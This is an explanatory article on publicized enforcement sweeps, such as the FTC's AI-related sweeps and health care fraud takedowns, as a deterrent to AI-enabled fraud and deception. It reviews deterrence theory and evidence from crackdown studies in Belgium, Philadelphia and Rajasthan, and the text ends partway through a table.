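# Publicized enforcement sweeps as a deterrent to AI misuse

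## What is a publicized enforcement sweep?

An enforcement sweep is a group of enforcement actions that authorities coordinate and announce together, usually under a name. The actions may be arrests, criminal charges, civil lawsuits or orders that bar a business from its trade. US health care prosecutors call their yearly sweep a "takedown", police tend to speak of a "crackdown", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the law against deceptive business practices, says "sweep". Officials publicize the actions to help the public recognize the scheme and to deter others who run similar schemes or might start one.

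Governments now use sweeps against the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), but the format is decades older. In 1995, the coalition of agencies behind Project Telesweep announced that it had taken legal action against 90 sellers of dubious business opportunities in two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Close Down 90 Outfits Fraudulently Luring Investors*. In 2000, the FTC's *Anti-Fraud Law Enforcement Sweeps* listed 49 such operations, with names like Project $cholar$cam and Operation vEnd Up Broke, and a total of 1,323 actions, or 27 per sweep. The FTC brought an average of only about six actions per sweep, and state and other federal agencies brought the rest.

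### How authorities put a sweep together

Ordinarily, a prosecutor files a case when the evidence is ready, and the prosecutor's office may or may not issue a press release. A fraudster three states away is unlikely to hear about the case. A sweep changes the timing of cases and how they are presented to the public. The law and the evidence stay the same, and each defendant still faces a separate case in a particular court.

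A coordinating office first chooses a type of offense and gathers matching cases from other offices. In the joint sweeps that the FTC described in the 1990s, law enforcers in many jurisdictions brought a large number of actions against one problem at the same time. For Operation False Alarm, which targeted people who raised money by pretending to represent police and fire services, the FTC listed the attorneys general of all 50 states among its partners.

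The cases then need a common date. Prosecutors can ask a court to keep a charge secret, or under seal, and unseal it when the others are ready. For the 2023 health care takedown, they unsealed cases over a two-week period, according to Good Morning America's *DOJ announces 78 people charged over $2.5 billion in false health care*. The 2025 takedown included nearly 190 federal and more than 90 state cases that prosecutors had charged or unsealed since June 9, according to infonews.ca's *More than 300 charged in $14.6 billion health care fraud schemes takedown*. The investigations behind them were much less synchronized, and some went back years, as The Independent's *Federal officials claim to have cracked the biggest health care fraud schemes* noted. Tony Maida, a former enforcement official at the US health department's Office of Inspector General, suggested in McDermott Will & Emery's *Historic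 Number of Medicare Fraud Arrests Could Signal More to Come* that the government had "packaged together" charges against 243 people to get media exposure and to deter.

Some sweeps group cases more loosely. Project Mailbox IV, which the agencies announced in January 2001, covered hundreds of actions taken over the past year against mail, fax and e-mail scams, according to the FTC's *Federal Agencies, State Attorneys General Crack down on Deceptive Mail Offers* (2001). Similarly, when the FTC announced the five cases of Operation AI Comply in September 2024, it had already filed one of them in June. Before the announcement, it had also brought several cases over AI claims one at a time.

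The announcement comes last and typically combines totals, seizures and a warning. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) has all three: $6.5 billion in alleged false claims, $182 million in seized cash, cars, jewelry and other assets, and a promise of prison for anyone who puts profit over patients. The 2026 takedown lasted two weeks, yet officials also counted 928 administrative cases that the Drug Enforcement Administration had brought since the previous October. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026) shows that prosecutors in South Dakota were still filing cases under the takedown's name in mid-August, eight weeks after the announcement. A sweep's headline number is therefore a count of what officials chose to put under one name. It may or may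 not reflect more enforcement than usual, and it doesn't measure how many offenders remain at large.

In street policing, Scott's guide for police departments, *The Benefits and Consequences of Police Crackdowns*, defines a crackdown as a sudden and dramatic increase in police presence, sanctions and threats of arrest, directed at certain offenses or at all offenses in certain places. Publicity is one of its basic elements, along with the heavier presence and the tougher or more certain sanctions. A drug dealer on a corner therefore runs a higher risk during a crackdown. A fraud sweep may involve no such increase. If prosecutors would have filed the same cases anyway, spread over the year, the sweep adds publicity but doesn't change a fraudster's chance of facing charges. Scott's guide deals with robbery, drunken driving, drug markets and similar problems, so its findings apply to fraud sweeps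 only with some caution.

### Four ways a sweep can reduce offending

Suppose that offending falls after a sweep. Four different mechanisms could be responsible, and only general deterrence relies mainly on the announcement.

General deterrence means that people the authorities did not catch refrain from offending because they fear punishment. It can work only if news of the punishment reaches them, through a press conference, an industry newsletter or gossip among offenders. Specific deterrence means that a person who has been punished refrains from offending again. It doesn't depend on publicity, because that person already knows about the punishment. But Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in *Deterrence*, a review of the research, that imprisonment either leaves later offending unchanged or slightly increases it, compared with penalties such as probation.

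Incapacitation reduces offending without relying on fear. Offending falls because the offender is in jail, or because a regulator has barred them from the trade or shut down their business. A doctor who can no longer bill Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, cannot defraud it with false bills, even if other doctors never hear about the case.

Disruption is a fall in offending caused by taking away offenders' servers, accounts, money or staff. The offenders may still be free and unafraid, but they have to rebuild. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined a global takedown of "booters", which are websites that sell attacks that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic. The study concluded that seizing infrastructure, together with messages aimed at customers and industry work against the faking of traffic sources, appeared to limit the market's growth in the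 short term. Because these measures ran at the same time, their separate effects are hard to determine. Publicity matters less here than in general deterrence, but customers who hear about a seizure may stop trusting the service with their money.

Announcements can also reduce losses by warning potential victims, even if offenders don't change their behavior. Jodie Bernstein, who directed consumer protection at the FTC in the 1990s, named both the consumer warning and the warning to would-be fraudsters as major benefits of sweeps. Complaints are therefore hard to use as a measure of a sweep's success, because a warning can lead more victims to report fraud. When the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) mailed a warning to 17,000 people who had acquired communications licenses through investment scams, reports of suspected license scams rose by 397 percent, according to an early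 annual fraud report from the FTC. The FTC considered the rise a success because the victims had learned what to report. The FCC also stopped accepting applications for paging licenses while agencies worked on the problem. This was a structural measure, meaning one that makes an offense harder or less profitable for everyone, including people who never read the news.

### The terms of deterrence theory

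Deterrence theory, which goes back to the Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, holds that people decide whether to offend by weighing what they may gain against what they may suffer.

*Certainty* is the probability that an offense leads to punishment. If 1,000 clinics send false bills and nine of them end up punished, certainty is 0.9 percent. Nagin points out that this figure is the product of several smaller probabilities:

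certainty = P(caught) × P(prosecuted, if caught) × P(convicted, if prosecuted) × P(punished, if convicted)

The figure of nine clinics could result, for instance, if investigators catch 2 percent of the cheats, prosecutors charge half of those caught, courts convict 90 percent of those charged, and every conviction brings a penalty. If courts convicted everyone charged, certainty would rise only from 0.9 to 1 percent, whereas catching twice as many cheats would double it to 1.8 percent.

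*Severity* is how heavy the punishment is. A 15-year sentence for billing Medicare for needless wound treatments is more severe than an order to repay the money.

*Swiftness*, which researchers also call celerity or immediacy, is how soon punishment follows the offense. A scam caller arrested within a month faces swifter justice than one arrested after five years. A sweep delays some cases because officials hold finished charges for a common announcement date. The delay may matter little, since Nagin finds that swiftness has been studied far less than certainty and that even its theoretical effect is ambiguous.

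*Perceived risk* is how likely a potential offender thinks punishment is, which may be far from the true probability. Someone who sells fake investments and has never heard of an arrest may put the risk at zero, even if investigators already have the bank records. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important deterrent factor shaping behavior, but also that researchers regard deterrence as a costly way to get minor gains in compliance.

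*Displacement* means that offenders move to another place, method, service or target instead of stopping. After US agencies concentrated on fraudulent prize promotions in 1996, complaints about them dropped, but Quebec and Ontario came to rank among the ten areas generating the most fraud complaints, with prize schemes among the most common. Changes of method can be subtler. In the 2026 takedown, prosecutors alleged that a hospice owner who feared Medicare's data analysis bought the names of people who had just died. Billing for them allegedly made the hospice's suspiciously high share of surviving patients look normal. If the charge is true, a high perceived risk led the owner to conceal the fraud better. According to Scott's guide, displacement is not inevitable and is seldom complete, so some reduction usually remains. Criminologists call a reduction that outlasts the crackdown *residual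 deterrence*.

Research supports the certainty of punishment as a deterrent much more than its severity. A study that Nagin singles out for its care found no detectable drop in offending when young people in Florida turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment. One reason may be ignorance. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, observes that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Nagin adds that the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of getting caught, and that little of it covers the later stages of prosecution and sentencing.

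A sweep usefully advertises that people got caught, but most of the deterrence that Nagin finds comes from police acting as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops an offense before it starts. Sweeps consist mostly of arrests and charges after the fact, and he sees only limited evidence that such arrests deter other people, apart from the effect of locking up the person arrested. Fraud may also respond less to policing in general. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply while fraud changed less. This is only one wartime episode, and some fraud probably went unrecorded because there were no police to take reports, but it fits the common-sense view that police on the street do little to prevent crimes committed by letter or telephone.

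A change in perceived risk also does not guarantee a change in behavior. Nagin describes a study by Randi Hjalmarsson in which young men raised their estimate of the chance of being jailed for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of criminal majority. Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they then offended less.

### Which conduct counts as AI misuse

AI misuse here means using AI to defraud, impersonate or abuse people, or deceiving customers when selling AI products. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a taxonomy of tactics, distinguishes exploiting what AI systems can do from attacking the systems themselves, such as by bypassing their safeguards. The sweeps mostly target exploitation and deceptive sales, which can happen even when the product has no working AI.

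Cloned voices and faces are the best-known tools of AI fraud. With a short recording, a scammer can imitate a relative's voice and call a family to say that someone is in jail and needs bail money. Fake video of a well-known person can promote an investment that does not exist. The FBI first reported AI-related scams separately in its 2025 figures, which included 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), or about $40,000 per complaint. Older adults accounted for $352 million of the total, according to AARP, the US organization for older people. These numbers depend on victims noticing that AI was involved and reporting it, so they are a poor guide to the true amount of AI fraud.

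AI-written scam messages are harder to spot. A language model can write fluently in the victim's own language and keep up a conversation for weeks. INTERPOL (2026) estimated that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, and warned of AI agents that can plan and carry out an entire fraud campaign. If that estimate is even roughly right, a sweep has to overcome a stronger financial incentive than it did with vending machine schemes.

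Sexual deepfakes are AI-generated or AI-altered images that show a real person naked or in a sexual act without consent. People often make them for reasons other than money. *Generative AI Misuse* treats sexual deepfakes of adults separately from child sexual abuse material, as the law generally does.

The remaining kind is deceptive AI products. A company may advertise a "robot lawyer" that it has never tested against a human lawyer, or sell online shops with the claim that their AI guarantees an income. False or unsupported claims about what an AI product does are called AI washing.

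The people behind these offenses have little in common. A firm that exaggerates what its software can do has a registered address, a bank account and executives who may read the FTC's announcements. Voice-cloning fraud can be the work of an organized group abroad, and INTERPOL links the growth of scam centers to organized crime and human trafficking, so the caller may be working under coercion. A sexual deepfake may come from a teenager with a phone app who has never heard of the relevant law. Investigators can easily reach some of these people but can hardly reach others, and news of a sweep will spread among them just as unevenly. For every kind of AI misuse, the question is whether a sweep changes the behavior of people the authorities did not catch.

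## Why would publicity make enforcement deter more?

Economists usually describe the decision to offend with a rule that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. A person offends if

x − pT > 0

where x is the gain from the offense, p is the probability of punishment and T is the penalty, converted into money. An announcement doesn't change how much a fraud earns, and it seldom changes the penalties in the law. It can change p, or rather the value of p that a potential offender has in mind.

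Suppose a man could make $20,000 by selling fake investments. A conviction would cost him $400,000, counting the fine, prison time and lost income. If he puts the probability of punishment, p, at 1 percent, the expected penalty pT is $4,000 and the scheme looks worthwhile. Then he reads about a sweep and raises his estimate to 3 percent. The expected penalty triples to $12,000, but that is still less than $20,000, so he goes ahead. He gives up only when p exceeds x/T, which is $20,000/$400,000, or 5 percent. If he had started at 4 percent, the same two-point rise would have brought his estimate to 6 percent and stopped him.

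The effect of a sweep therefore depends on how many people are close to their thresholds. This may be partly why the young men in Hjalmarsson's study perceived a higher risk of jail but did not clearly offend less. The threshold also rises with the gain from the crime. If AI makes a fraud 4.5 times as profitable, as INTERPOL estimates, this man's threshold rises from 5 to 22.5 percent.

Accurate publicity should lead people who underestimated the risk of getting caught to raise their estimates, and people who overestimated it to lower theirs. If potential offenders are already about right on average, it isn't obvious why publicity would increase deterrence overall.

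### Announcing where the checks will be

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that honest publicity can reduce crime even when nobody misjudges the risk. In its example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would commit one unless they were certain that the police would catch them. The police cannot tell the two groups apart and have the staff to check only 50 people. If they check 50 at random, everyone faces a 50 percent chance of a check. That deters none of the 50 who are inclined to offend, so the crime rate is one half.

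Now suppose half of the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue eyes, and eye color has nothing to do with criminality. The police announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen and nobody else. No brown-eyed citizen offends, because the police would certainly catch them. Of the 50 blue-eyed citizens, the 25 who are inclined to offend do so. The crime rate falls to one quarter with the same 50 checks.

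The policy works only if the police announce it. If they secretly checked all the brown-eyed citizens, people would still put their chance of a check at 50 percent, and 50 crimes would take place. The police would catch 25 offenders, the same number that random checks catch on average. When the police announce the checks, they catch nobody, because the people they check have not offended. An agency that judged itself by arrests would therefore rank the announced checks last, even though they are the best of these policies.

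In the general model, people differ in how much they stand to gain, and the police know the spread of gains but not who has which. F(pT) is the share of people whose gain does not exceed the expected penalty, so in a group that faces probability p, the share who offend is 1 − F(pT). The police can afford an average probability of P. They can give everyone that probability, or they can watch a share μ of the population at a high probability and the rest at a low one, as long as

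μp(high) + (1 − μ)p(low) = P

Which policy is better depends on how offending responds to risk. These invented figures show the share of people who offend in two towns at different levels of checking:

| Chance of a check | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

Suppose the police in each town can give residents an average 10 percent chance of being checked. If they spread their checks evenly, 9 percent of people offend in town A and 6 percent in town B. If they give half of the residents a 20 percent chance and leave the other half alone, 7 percent offend in both towns. Concentration reduces offending in town A, where light checking deters hardly anyone, but increases it in town B, where light checking already achieves most of the deterrence. A crackdown can help only if the curve 1 − F(pT) is not convex throughout. Eeckhout and colleagues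 also prove that dividing people into more than two groups generally brings no further gain. When a crackdown is optimal and the police get slightly more resources, they should extend it to more people without changing its intensity. In the example with 100 citizens, a 51st check would bring one more person into the watched group and lower the expected crime rate from 25 to 24.5 percent.

The case for a crackdown is stronger when an authority can find more cases than it can process, because a closely watched group offends less and so produces fewer cases per check. Fraud prosecutors may be in this position, since software can flag thousands of suspicious bills but a trial takes months.

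All of this assumes that offenders can't easily move from the watched group to the unwatched one. If brown-eyed citizens could put on blue contact lenses, the 25 who were inclined to offend would do so, and the crime rate would return to one half. An early version of the economists' work, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2004), acknowledged that a publicized crackdown might merely push crime to other times and places, and used only data from highways, where a driver gains no time by taking another road.

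The data came from the Belgian province of East Flanders, where the police used newspapers, radio, the internet, shops and restaurants to announce radar controls on particular stretches of highway. To avoid a control, a driver would have had to take country roads with traffic lights, or travel hours earlier or later to save about three minutes. On the A10 highway, an announcement raised the estimated chance of passing an active radar from 0.8 to 20 percent. After adjusting for traffic, season and similar factors, Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that the share of drivers who sped, initially about 3 percent, fell by 5 to 15.5 percent of its level. On a shorter highway it fell by only 2 to 4 percent. They still judged that the benefit of issuing more tickets in this way was close to the cost. But the response is small for a 24-fold increase in risk that the police had truthfully advertised,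 and few fraud agencies could raise the risk that much.

These controls also differ from most sweeps in their timing. The Belgian police announced a control before drivers set out. When a fraud sweep ends, officials announce cases against people who have already offended, which may reveal little about whom investigators will watch next. If a sweep is named after a particular scheme, sellers of that scheme may expect more attention afterward. But nothing in the model implies that a press release that only totals last year's cases would deter anyone.

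Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked when an authority should reveal what it will check, and compared speeding with school exams. Students who find learning hard may study nothing if the exam could cover anything, so Lazear concluded that a teacher should tell them what it will require. The same logic applies to speeding. If ten patrols each cover one kilometer of a 100-kilometer highway and drivers don't know where, speeding on any given kilometer carries a 10 percent chance of a $200 fine, or an expected penalty of $20. If speeding on each kilometer is worth $30 to drivers, secret patrols deter nobody, but publishing their locations slows traffic on the ten patrolled kilometers. If it is worth only $15, secret patrols deter everyone, and publishing the locations frees drivers to speed on the other 90.

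An agency should therefore name its targets when its resources are small compared with what offenders can earn, which is probably the usual situation in fraud. Eeckhout and colleagues point out that Lazear's scheme has no checks outside the announced targets, and that an authority can usually do better by keeping a smaller chance of checks there.

### The crackdown as a bluff

The criminologists Lawrence Sherman and H. Laurence Ross offered an older explanation, that people do misjudge the risk. A sudden show of force makes people think the police are everywhere, and they keep thinking so after the extra patrols end. The probability of punishment might rise from 1 to 10 percent during a crackdown and then drop back to 1 percent, while people go on behaving for weeks as if it were 10. Sherman called this lingering deterrence a "free bonus" because it requires no extra patrols. He proposed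 short crackdowns that rotate among targets, and advised the police to publicize the start of a crackdown heavily and keep its end, the "backdown", secret.

The economists' account implies that people should know exactly where the heavy checking is, because concentrating it has no effect otherwise. Sherman and Ross instead wanted to keep people guessing about where and when the police would act, since people who can't work out the risk may assume it is high.

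Sherman warned that the bluff would stop working if it were overused. If the true chance of punishment is 1 percent per offense, about 74 percent of people who offend 30 times will never be punished. If the chance were 10 percent, only about 4 percent would escape punishment. Someone who has offended 30 times without being punished therefore has good reason to doubt the 10 percent figure. People who stopped out of fear don't get this experience, but they may hear about it from others who carried on. After a few rounds they also learn that enforcement eases after every crackdown, and they take the next announcement less seriously. A yearly sweep on a predictable date runs this risk unless the agency keeps pursuing the same offense between sweeps.

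Eeckhout and colleagues object that the bluff requires people to be systematically wrong. They also found no general alarm effect in Belgium, where drivers did not slow down on days when the police had announced a control on another highway. The Belgian result is fairly weak evidence against Sherman, though, because the police told drivers which stretch they would watch, so drivers elsewhere had little reason for alarm. The bluff is also mainly about what people believe after a crackdown ends. If the bluff works at all, it should work best on people who offend rarely and have few contacts in the trade, because they have the least chance to discover the true risk.

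### Convictions as news about the regulator

*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) explains why deterrence might outlast a burst of enforcement even if offenders reason correctly. In its model, a regulator faces a long series of firms, one per period. Each firm decides whether to offend at the same time as the regulator decides whether to inspect. A firm that offends during an inspection is publicly convicted, but outsiders don't learn of inspections that find nothing. The regulator gains from convictions but bears a cost for each period of inspection, plus an extra cost whenever it starts inspecting after a pause. The FTC, for example, had to set up a forensics laboratory and hire experts when it began to pursue large companies for privacy offenses in the late 2000s.

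A conviction proves to firms that the regulator was inspecting. The regulator has a reason to continue, because it would have to pay the start-up cost again if it stopped and later resumed. Firms understand this, so they correctly believe that the risk of being caught is high after a conviction, and fewer of them offend. If time passes without another conviction, they increasingly suspect that the regulator has stopped, and offending climbs back to its usual level until the next conviction. Without the start-up cost, offending would not fall after a conviction, because firms could not use last month's inspection to predict whether there would be one this month.

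*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015), using an earlier version of the model, approximates the length of the lull when the regulator is patient as the cost of switching into and out of inspection divided by the cost of inspecting for one period. If switching costs $900,000 in total and a month of inspections costs $100,000, the lull lasts about nine months.

On this account, a press release deters because readers infer that an enforcement team exists and is still working. They would therefore learn more from the first sweep against a new kind of scheme than from the tenth against an old one. A sweep that ends an enforcement project would also deter less than one that begins it, at least if offenders can tell the difference.

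Higher start-up costs lengthen the lull in offending, but they also make the regulator slower to return, so more firms offend once the lull is over. A long lull therefore does not necessarily mean that an agency is good. Dilmé and Garrett found that when the regulator can act frequently, lower start-up costs reduce offending in the long run. They also found that, under the same condition, a regulator that disclosed all its inspections would face more offending than one that disclosed only its convictions, because firms could see when nobody was inspecting. Publicizing cases can therefore reduce offending, while disclosing an agency's workload can increase it.

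This model and the bluff both produce a lull, but they differ on the true risk of inspection. In a pure bluff, people overreact to a conviction while the true risk stays the same, so further convictions must become rarer during the lull because fewer people offend. If the regulator really is more active, further convictions may become rarer or more common. A rise in convictions just after a publicized case would therefore count against a pure bluff. Evidence about people's beliefs can't distinguish the two explanations on its own. When residents of Georgetown still thought the risk was high a month after a police crackdown had ended, Dilmé and Garrett attributed this to incomplete information, but others might attribute it to a psychological bias.

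The regulator in the main model wants convictions, as a career-minded official might. Dilmé and Garrett also considered a regulator that cares only about preventing offenses. Lulls can still occur in that case, but offending can also stay high permanently, with the regulator never inspecting because it expects that a conviction would deter nobody. If some neglected kinds of fraud fit this description, one well-publicized case would achieve little, and the agency would have to convince offenders that it had changed its behavior.

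### How higher penalties could increase offending

Officials often use a sweep to advertise long sentences. In Becker's rule, a higher penalty can only reduce offending, but Dilmé and Garrett found in the 2015 version of their paper that a permanent increase in the penalty raises offending in the long run.

Suppose all potential offenders are like the seller of fake investments, with a gain of $20,000, a penalty of $400,000 and therefore a threshold of 5 percent. The chance of inspection then settles at exactly 5 percent, because if it were higher, nobody would offend and the regulator would be wasting its money, and if it were lower, everyone would offend and the regulator would rush to inspect. Outside the lulls, offending settles at the level that makes it just worthwhile for the regulator to start inspecting, say one offense every five months. That level depends on the regulator's costs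 and rewards, not on the size of the penalty.

A conviction requires an offense and an inspection in the same month, which happens in 1 percent of months (5 percent of 20 percent). A typical cycle therefore has 100 ordinary months with 20 offenses, then a nine-month lull with none, so offenses occur in 18.3 percent of months on average. If the penalty doubles to $800,000, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent and the regulator inspects half as often. Convictions become rarer, and 200 ordinary months with 40 offenses pass before each nine-month lull. The average rises to 19.1 percent because there are fewer lulls.

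The increase in this example is small and comes only later. A sharp rise in the penalty first causes its own lull, so anyone who evaluated only the first few months would conclude that the tougher law had worked.

The model produces this result only if switching is costly, potential offenders are fairly similar and, most importantly, the regulator is free to inspect less when penalties rise. Without a switching cost, the penalty has no effect on offending. Dilmé and Garrett expected the opposite result for a regulator that always inspects somewhere and only rotates among industries, because higher penalties would not reduce its total effort. They also noted that people in laboratory versions of the game tend to respond to their own payoffs, which suggests that higher penalties would reduce offending there. The 2017 version leaves the result out of its main text. The result is best read as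 a warning that an agency may relax when the law gets tougher, but a fraud unit with a fixed budget and a backlog of cases has little opportunity to do so.

### What must be true of the audience

A sweep can deter only people who hear about it. Researchers can test this by asking people in a trade whether they know of the sweep, or by telling a random selection of them about it and comparing how the two groups behave afterward.

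People who hear the news must also believe that it bears on their own risk. In the optimal-crackdown model, they believe this because the police do what they announced. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, they believe it because an agency that has just spent resources to start enforcing is likely to continue. A bluff can deter without any real increase in risk, but only while people's experience doesn't undermine their belief. If yearly sweeps work mainly as bluffs, people should respond less each year, with the fastest decline among frequent offenders.

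A person with little to lose has a small T, so their expected penalty is small even if they believe the news and p is high. The expected penalty is zero for someone no court can reach. Among people who have heard the same news, those with a license, savings or a reputation should therefore respond more than anonymous sellers with no assets. A large gain x can also keep even a worried person above the threshold.

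Finally, the offender must be unable to switch easily to something the authorities are not watching. A fall in complaints about one scheme is weak evidence of deterrence if the sellers can switch to another scheme or run the same one from another country. A convincing test would follow the sellers, or at least count complaints about the schemes and places they could most easily move to.

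## What happens when crackdowns and publicity are measured?

Crackdowns usually reduce offending at first, but the effect tends to fade. In Sherman's 1990 review of 18 police crackdowns, 15 showed an initial effect. Most of these effects then decayed, sometimes while the extra police were still on the street. Five studies that also had data from after the crackdown found residual deterrence. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, noted that Ross had reached much the same conclusion about drunk-driving campaigns.

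Much of this evidence comes from before-and-after studies of police operations. Police tend to crack down when a problem is unusually bad, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. In his guide for the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, Scott adds that researchers mostly study well-planned crackdowns, because they don't expect to learn much from the others. A typical crackdown may therefore do worse than the reviews suggest.

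It isn't clear why the effects fade. One explanation is Sherman's bluff, which offenders eventually see through. Nagin suggested another, that a crackdown might deter people simply because they no longer know what the risk is, and that the effect would wear off as they found out. Decision theorists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Most people, for example, would rather bet on a lottery with a known 50 percent chance of winning $10 than on one whose odds are drawn at random, even if the average chance is the same.

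The difference matters to an agency that plans a sweep every year. A bluff loses its effect with repetition, but people still dislike unknown odds even after being told that the two lotteries are equivalent. If ambiguity deters them, an agency that kept changing its methods could preserve some of the initial effect. Nagin saw no evidence that could decide between the two explanations. The effect may also fade because police often become less rigorous as a crackdown goes on.

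A randomized experiment in Philadelphia allowed a cleaner test. In 2009, the police sent 240 rookie officers to patrol 60 violent hot spots on foot, some for 22 weeks and others for 12, and violent crime fell by 23 percent relative to control areas. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013), in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, found that the effect decayed in the areas with 22 weeks of patrols but not in those with 12, which supports Sherman's advice to keep crackdowns short. The comparison is imperfect because the longer patrols began in March and the shorter ones in July.

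Neither group of areas showed any residual deterrence relative to the control areas, even though some commanders kept a thinner foot patrol going after the experiment. In earlier studies, the effect of raids on crack houses was gone within two weeks, whereas drug markets in Jersey City had fewer calls about disorder than comparable markets for seven months after a crackdown. An agency can't count on residual deterrence lasting for any particular length of time, or occurring at all.

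### Certainty, severity and what offenders believe

Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed economic research on crime, mostly from the previous twenty years. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment, but they called the overall evidence for deterrence mixed. Nagin likewise considers the chance of getting caught the most important factor.

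Sorg and colleagues cite an estimate that California's "three strikes" law, which requires 25 years to life for certain repeat offenders, deters 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of $4.6 billion, or about $150,000 per crime. The same money spent on additional police might prevent about a million crimes. Harsher penalties can also backfire by making punishment less certain. Ross concluded that tougher drunk-driving laws commonly failed because judges and juries considered the penalties excessive and refused to convict. When officials announce a sweep, saying that investigators found the offenders is therefore probably more useful than promising long prison terms.

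People may not notice such facts. In many surveys, those who think arrest is likely generally report less offending. Fear of arrest may deter them, or people who offend and get away with it may lower their estimates of the risk. To separate these explanations, some researchers interviewed the same people every year and checked whether the risk they perceived at the start of a year predicted their offending during it. Early studies of this kind found only a weak link. Nagin and a colleague later reanalyzed some of the data and found clearer signs of deterrence. By 1998, Nagin considered it largely settled that people respond to the risk they perceive.

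He was much less confident that governments can change that perception, and called knowledge of the link "virtually nonexistent". The few studies available gave mixed answers:

- In a survey of more than 1,000 convicted felons, those who had been arrested more often per crime thought that arrest was more likely.
- Taxpayers thought that detection was more likely for larger amounts and for false deductions than for hidden cash income, which is roughly how tax enforcement works.
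- In scenarios about drunk driving, changing circumstances such as the length of the drive home hardly altered people's estimates of the risk of arrest.

People seem to learn something about the risk of getting caught from personal experience and from visible means of detection. Workers know without any publicity that their employer reports their wages to the tax authority, and nearly all of them declare those wages. A sweep announcement has to persuade people who may have neither experienced enforcement nor seen how investigators work.

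Nagin also asked whether people estimate the risk of being caught separately for each crime or have one general sense of how effective the authorities are, but he found no evidence either way. If they have a general sense, a sweep against fake charities might also worry people who sell fake investments. Otherwise, the charity fraudsters may switch to selling fake investments.

Offenders may also get their news from different places than the general public, as Scott warns. San Diego police took this into account when they tried to break up a crack market on University Avenue. They gave drug users fliers declaring the street off-limits, and officers leaving the jail after dropping off a prisoner heard him reading one aloud to other inmates. The police also leaked word of coming sweeps, only some of which took place. Complaints about drug dealing on the street all but ceased. This account comes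 from the department's own award application, so it is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but the police did find a way to reach the people they wanted to deter.

### A randomized crackdown in Rajasthan

Few randomized trials have tested where police should concentrate a crackdown. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports one arranged with the police of the Indian state of Rajasthan, who had hardly ever checked drivers for alcohol. At control stations, surveyors saw a checkpoint on only seven of 925 nights.

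The experiment covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Some stations held no checkpoints, and the others held them on one, two or three evenings a week, from 7 to 10 p.m. At some of the stations with checkpoints, police always used the road that the local chief considered best for catching drunk drivers, while at others they rotated at random among the chief's three best roads. The researchers also randomized when each station stopped, to distinguish the effect of ending the campaign from that of a change of season.

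Across all the stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, compared with the control stations, over the campaign and the 90 days after it. That is about 70 deaths averted. The abstract gives these percentages as the effect of rotating checkpoints alone, but in the detailed results they cover both strategies. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 29 percent and night deaths by 30 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The difference between the two strategies is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

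Drivers evidently learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. The more often police checked the same road, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night. There was no such decline at rotating checkpoints. Where police held at least two checks a week, the chief's favorite road lost its advantage within two weeks.

Some drunk driving may have moved to other hours. Daytime accidents rose during the campaign in areas where police stations used rotating checkpoints, perhaps because committed drinkers started earlier, and Duflo and colleagues found no significant change in accidents for day and night combined. The campaign may still have reduced total accidents. Only about a third of accidents happened at night, so a 17 percent fall at night would lower the total by about 6 percent, which is hard to detect.

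The campaign also affected far more people than it targeted. Traffic past the checkpoint sites fell by 28 percent, although only 2 or 3 percent of drivers were drunk. Unlicensed drivers and sober drivers who wanted to avoid the delay may have stayed away.

The Rajasthan crackdown had a lasting effect, unlike the foot patrols in Philadelphia. At stations with rotating checkpoints, the reduction in night accidents was almost as large in the 90 days after the campaign as during it. Soon after the campaign ended, police at 109 stations held one last check on the chief's second-best road. They caught 67 percent fewer drunk drivers at stations that had taken part than at control stations. At the rate drunk drivers were returning, the effect would have taken about 91 days to disappear. The results may differ from Philadelphia's because checkpoints were news in a place that had never had any. This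 fits Dilmé and Garrett's model, in which people learn more from evidence that enforcement has started than from another case brought by an agency they already know is active.

### What Rajasthan implies for announcing in advance

The failure of the fixed checkpoints is consistent with Eeckhout and colleagues' argument for concentrating checks and telling people where they are, because that argument requires that offenders can't easily go elsewhere. The drivers on the Belgian highways had no good alternative route, whereas drivers in Rajasthan took another road. Announcing the exact location would probably have helped them do so sooner.

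Police can instead announce that a campaign has started and keep the locations to themselves. Duflo and colleagues considered testing this, but they could not be sure that the news would reach all drivers in time. They simulated it instead, with a model of how drivers learn that they had fitted to the results of the experiment. The simulated police could hold 20 checkpoints per station in 90 days:

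| What drivers believe at the start | Announcement? | Best length of campaign | Checkpoints on the favorite road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Rajasthan's drivers believed | No | 82 days | 35% | 36% |
| What Rajasthan's drivers believed | Yes | 77 days | 20% | 46% |
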